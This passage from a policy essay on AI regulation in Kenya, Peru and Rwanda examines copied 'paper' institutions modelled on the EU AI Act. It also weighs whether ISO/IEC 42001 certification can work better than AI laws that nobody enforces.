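CIPIT describes a debate in Kenya over whether to pass a law before or after the country carries out its AI strategy and finishes its national AI policy. The draft policy proposes a National AI and Emerging Technologies Council, while the Bill would have created a Commissioner, so there was a real risk that the two institutions would overlap. The Senate committee chose to wait for the policy, for stated reasons unrelated to the standard.

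The evidence that standards delay laws is weak outside experiments and models. The evidence that they prepare for laws is somewhat better, but it comes mainly from countries where a regulator already existed to take over the standard. Where there is no regulator, a standard can make a future regulator's work easier without making it more likely that one will be created.

### Copied institutions

A law can also exist mostly on paper. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argue in *Building State Capability* (2017) that governments often copy the form of institutions that work elsewhere without acquiring their function. They call this isomorphic mimicry. A country passes a model law, or opens an agency with the right name, and wins approval from donors and investors whether or not anything changes. The idea extends to states what Meyer and Rowan said about firms that adopt procedures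 to look legitimate. Uganda is a frequent example. The monitoring organisation Global Integrity gave its anti-corruption laws a nearly perfect score while corruption remained widespread.

AI laws are likely to be copied in this way. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) reports that the Bill borrowed heavily from the EU's AI Act. The EU can rely on regulators in 27 countries and a large industry of testing laboratories. Kenya would have had one new office. According to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya moves to create AI watchdog*, its commissioner would have been appointed by the president with parliament's approval and had authority over AI in the public and private sectors. Such an office could have the same powers as a European regulator but no one able to test a credit model.

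Peru's decree also follows the European model, according to CELE's *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), a report from a research centre on freedom of expression. But it leaves out some of the detail that makes that model work. The EU's Act lists the specific kinds of decision that count as high-risk, while Peru's decree uses broader categories that leave firms unsure whether they are covered. Both restrict real-time face recognition and other biometric identification in public places, but Peru allows it in preliminary investigations of a long list of crimes and doesn't specifically require a judge's prior approval. CELE also finds that the decree's transparency duties fall mainly on private companies, with no equivalent for the state.

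Copying isn't always empty, however. Peru added provisions that the EU's Act lacks, such as the duty on public bodies to use ISO/IEC 42001 and later deadlines for poorer regions. New institutions also need time. Rwanda assigned the monitoring of its AI policy to a Responsible AI Office, and CIPIT found that the public record doesn't yet show how much practical effect the country's arrangements have had. The office may be a copy without a function, or it may be that nobody has published the results.

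A national edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is an even more direct copy than a law borrowed from another country. But the standard has one advantage over a copied law. It comes with its own inspectors, who can audit a Nairobi firm even if nobody in the Kenyan government understands AI.

This is the basis for arguing that an imperfect standard may work better than a statute that nobody enforces. Prakash and Potoski make a similar argument about pollution in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, pointing out that politicians may write bad laws and that governments may lack the resources to enforce complicated ones. For people who see regulation this way, voluntary programmes offer another means of getting firms to serve the public. The fall in sulphur dioxide in countries with lax rules supports this position, since certified factories may cut emissions where an unenforced limit does not.

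The argument works best for firms that want a certificate. Other firms are unlikely to adopt the standard, so for them even an unenforced law is probably better, because it can be enforced later. Kenya's Data Protection Act came into force in November 2019, a year before the country had a Commissioner and about three years before the first fine. Because the law was already in place, the Commissioner could act against phone lenders as soon as there were staff to do it.

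Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock advise governments to begin with a problem that people have, try a small remedy, see whether it works and adjust it. They would probably not recommend starting with a complete AI law or a complete standard. Kenya's central bank, for example, could sample refused applications from five licensed lenders and arrange small loans for some of those applicants anyway, to find out how many repay. It might need new powers or the lenders' consent, and somebody would have to cover the losses. But it would learn something about wrongful refusals that no certificate records and that a regulator with a copied law would still have to find out.
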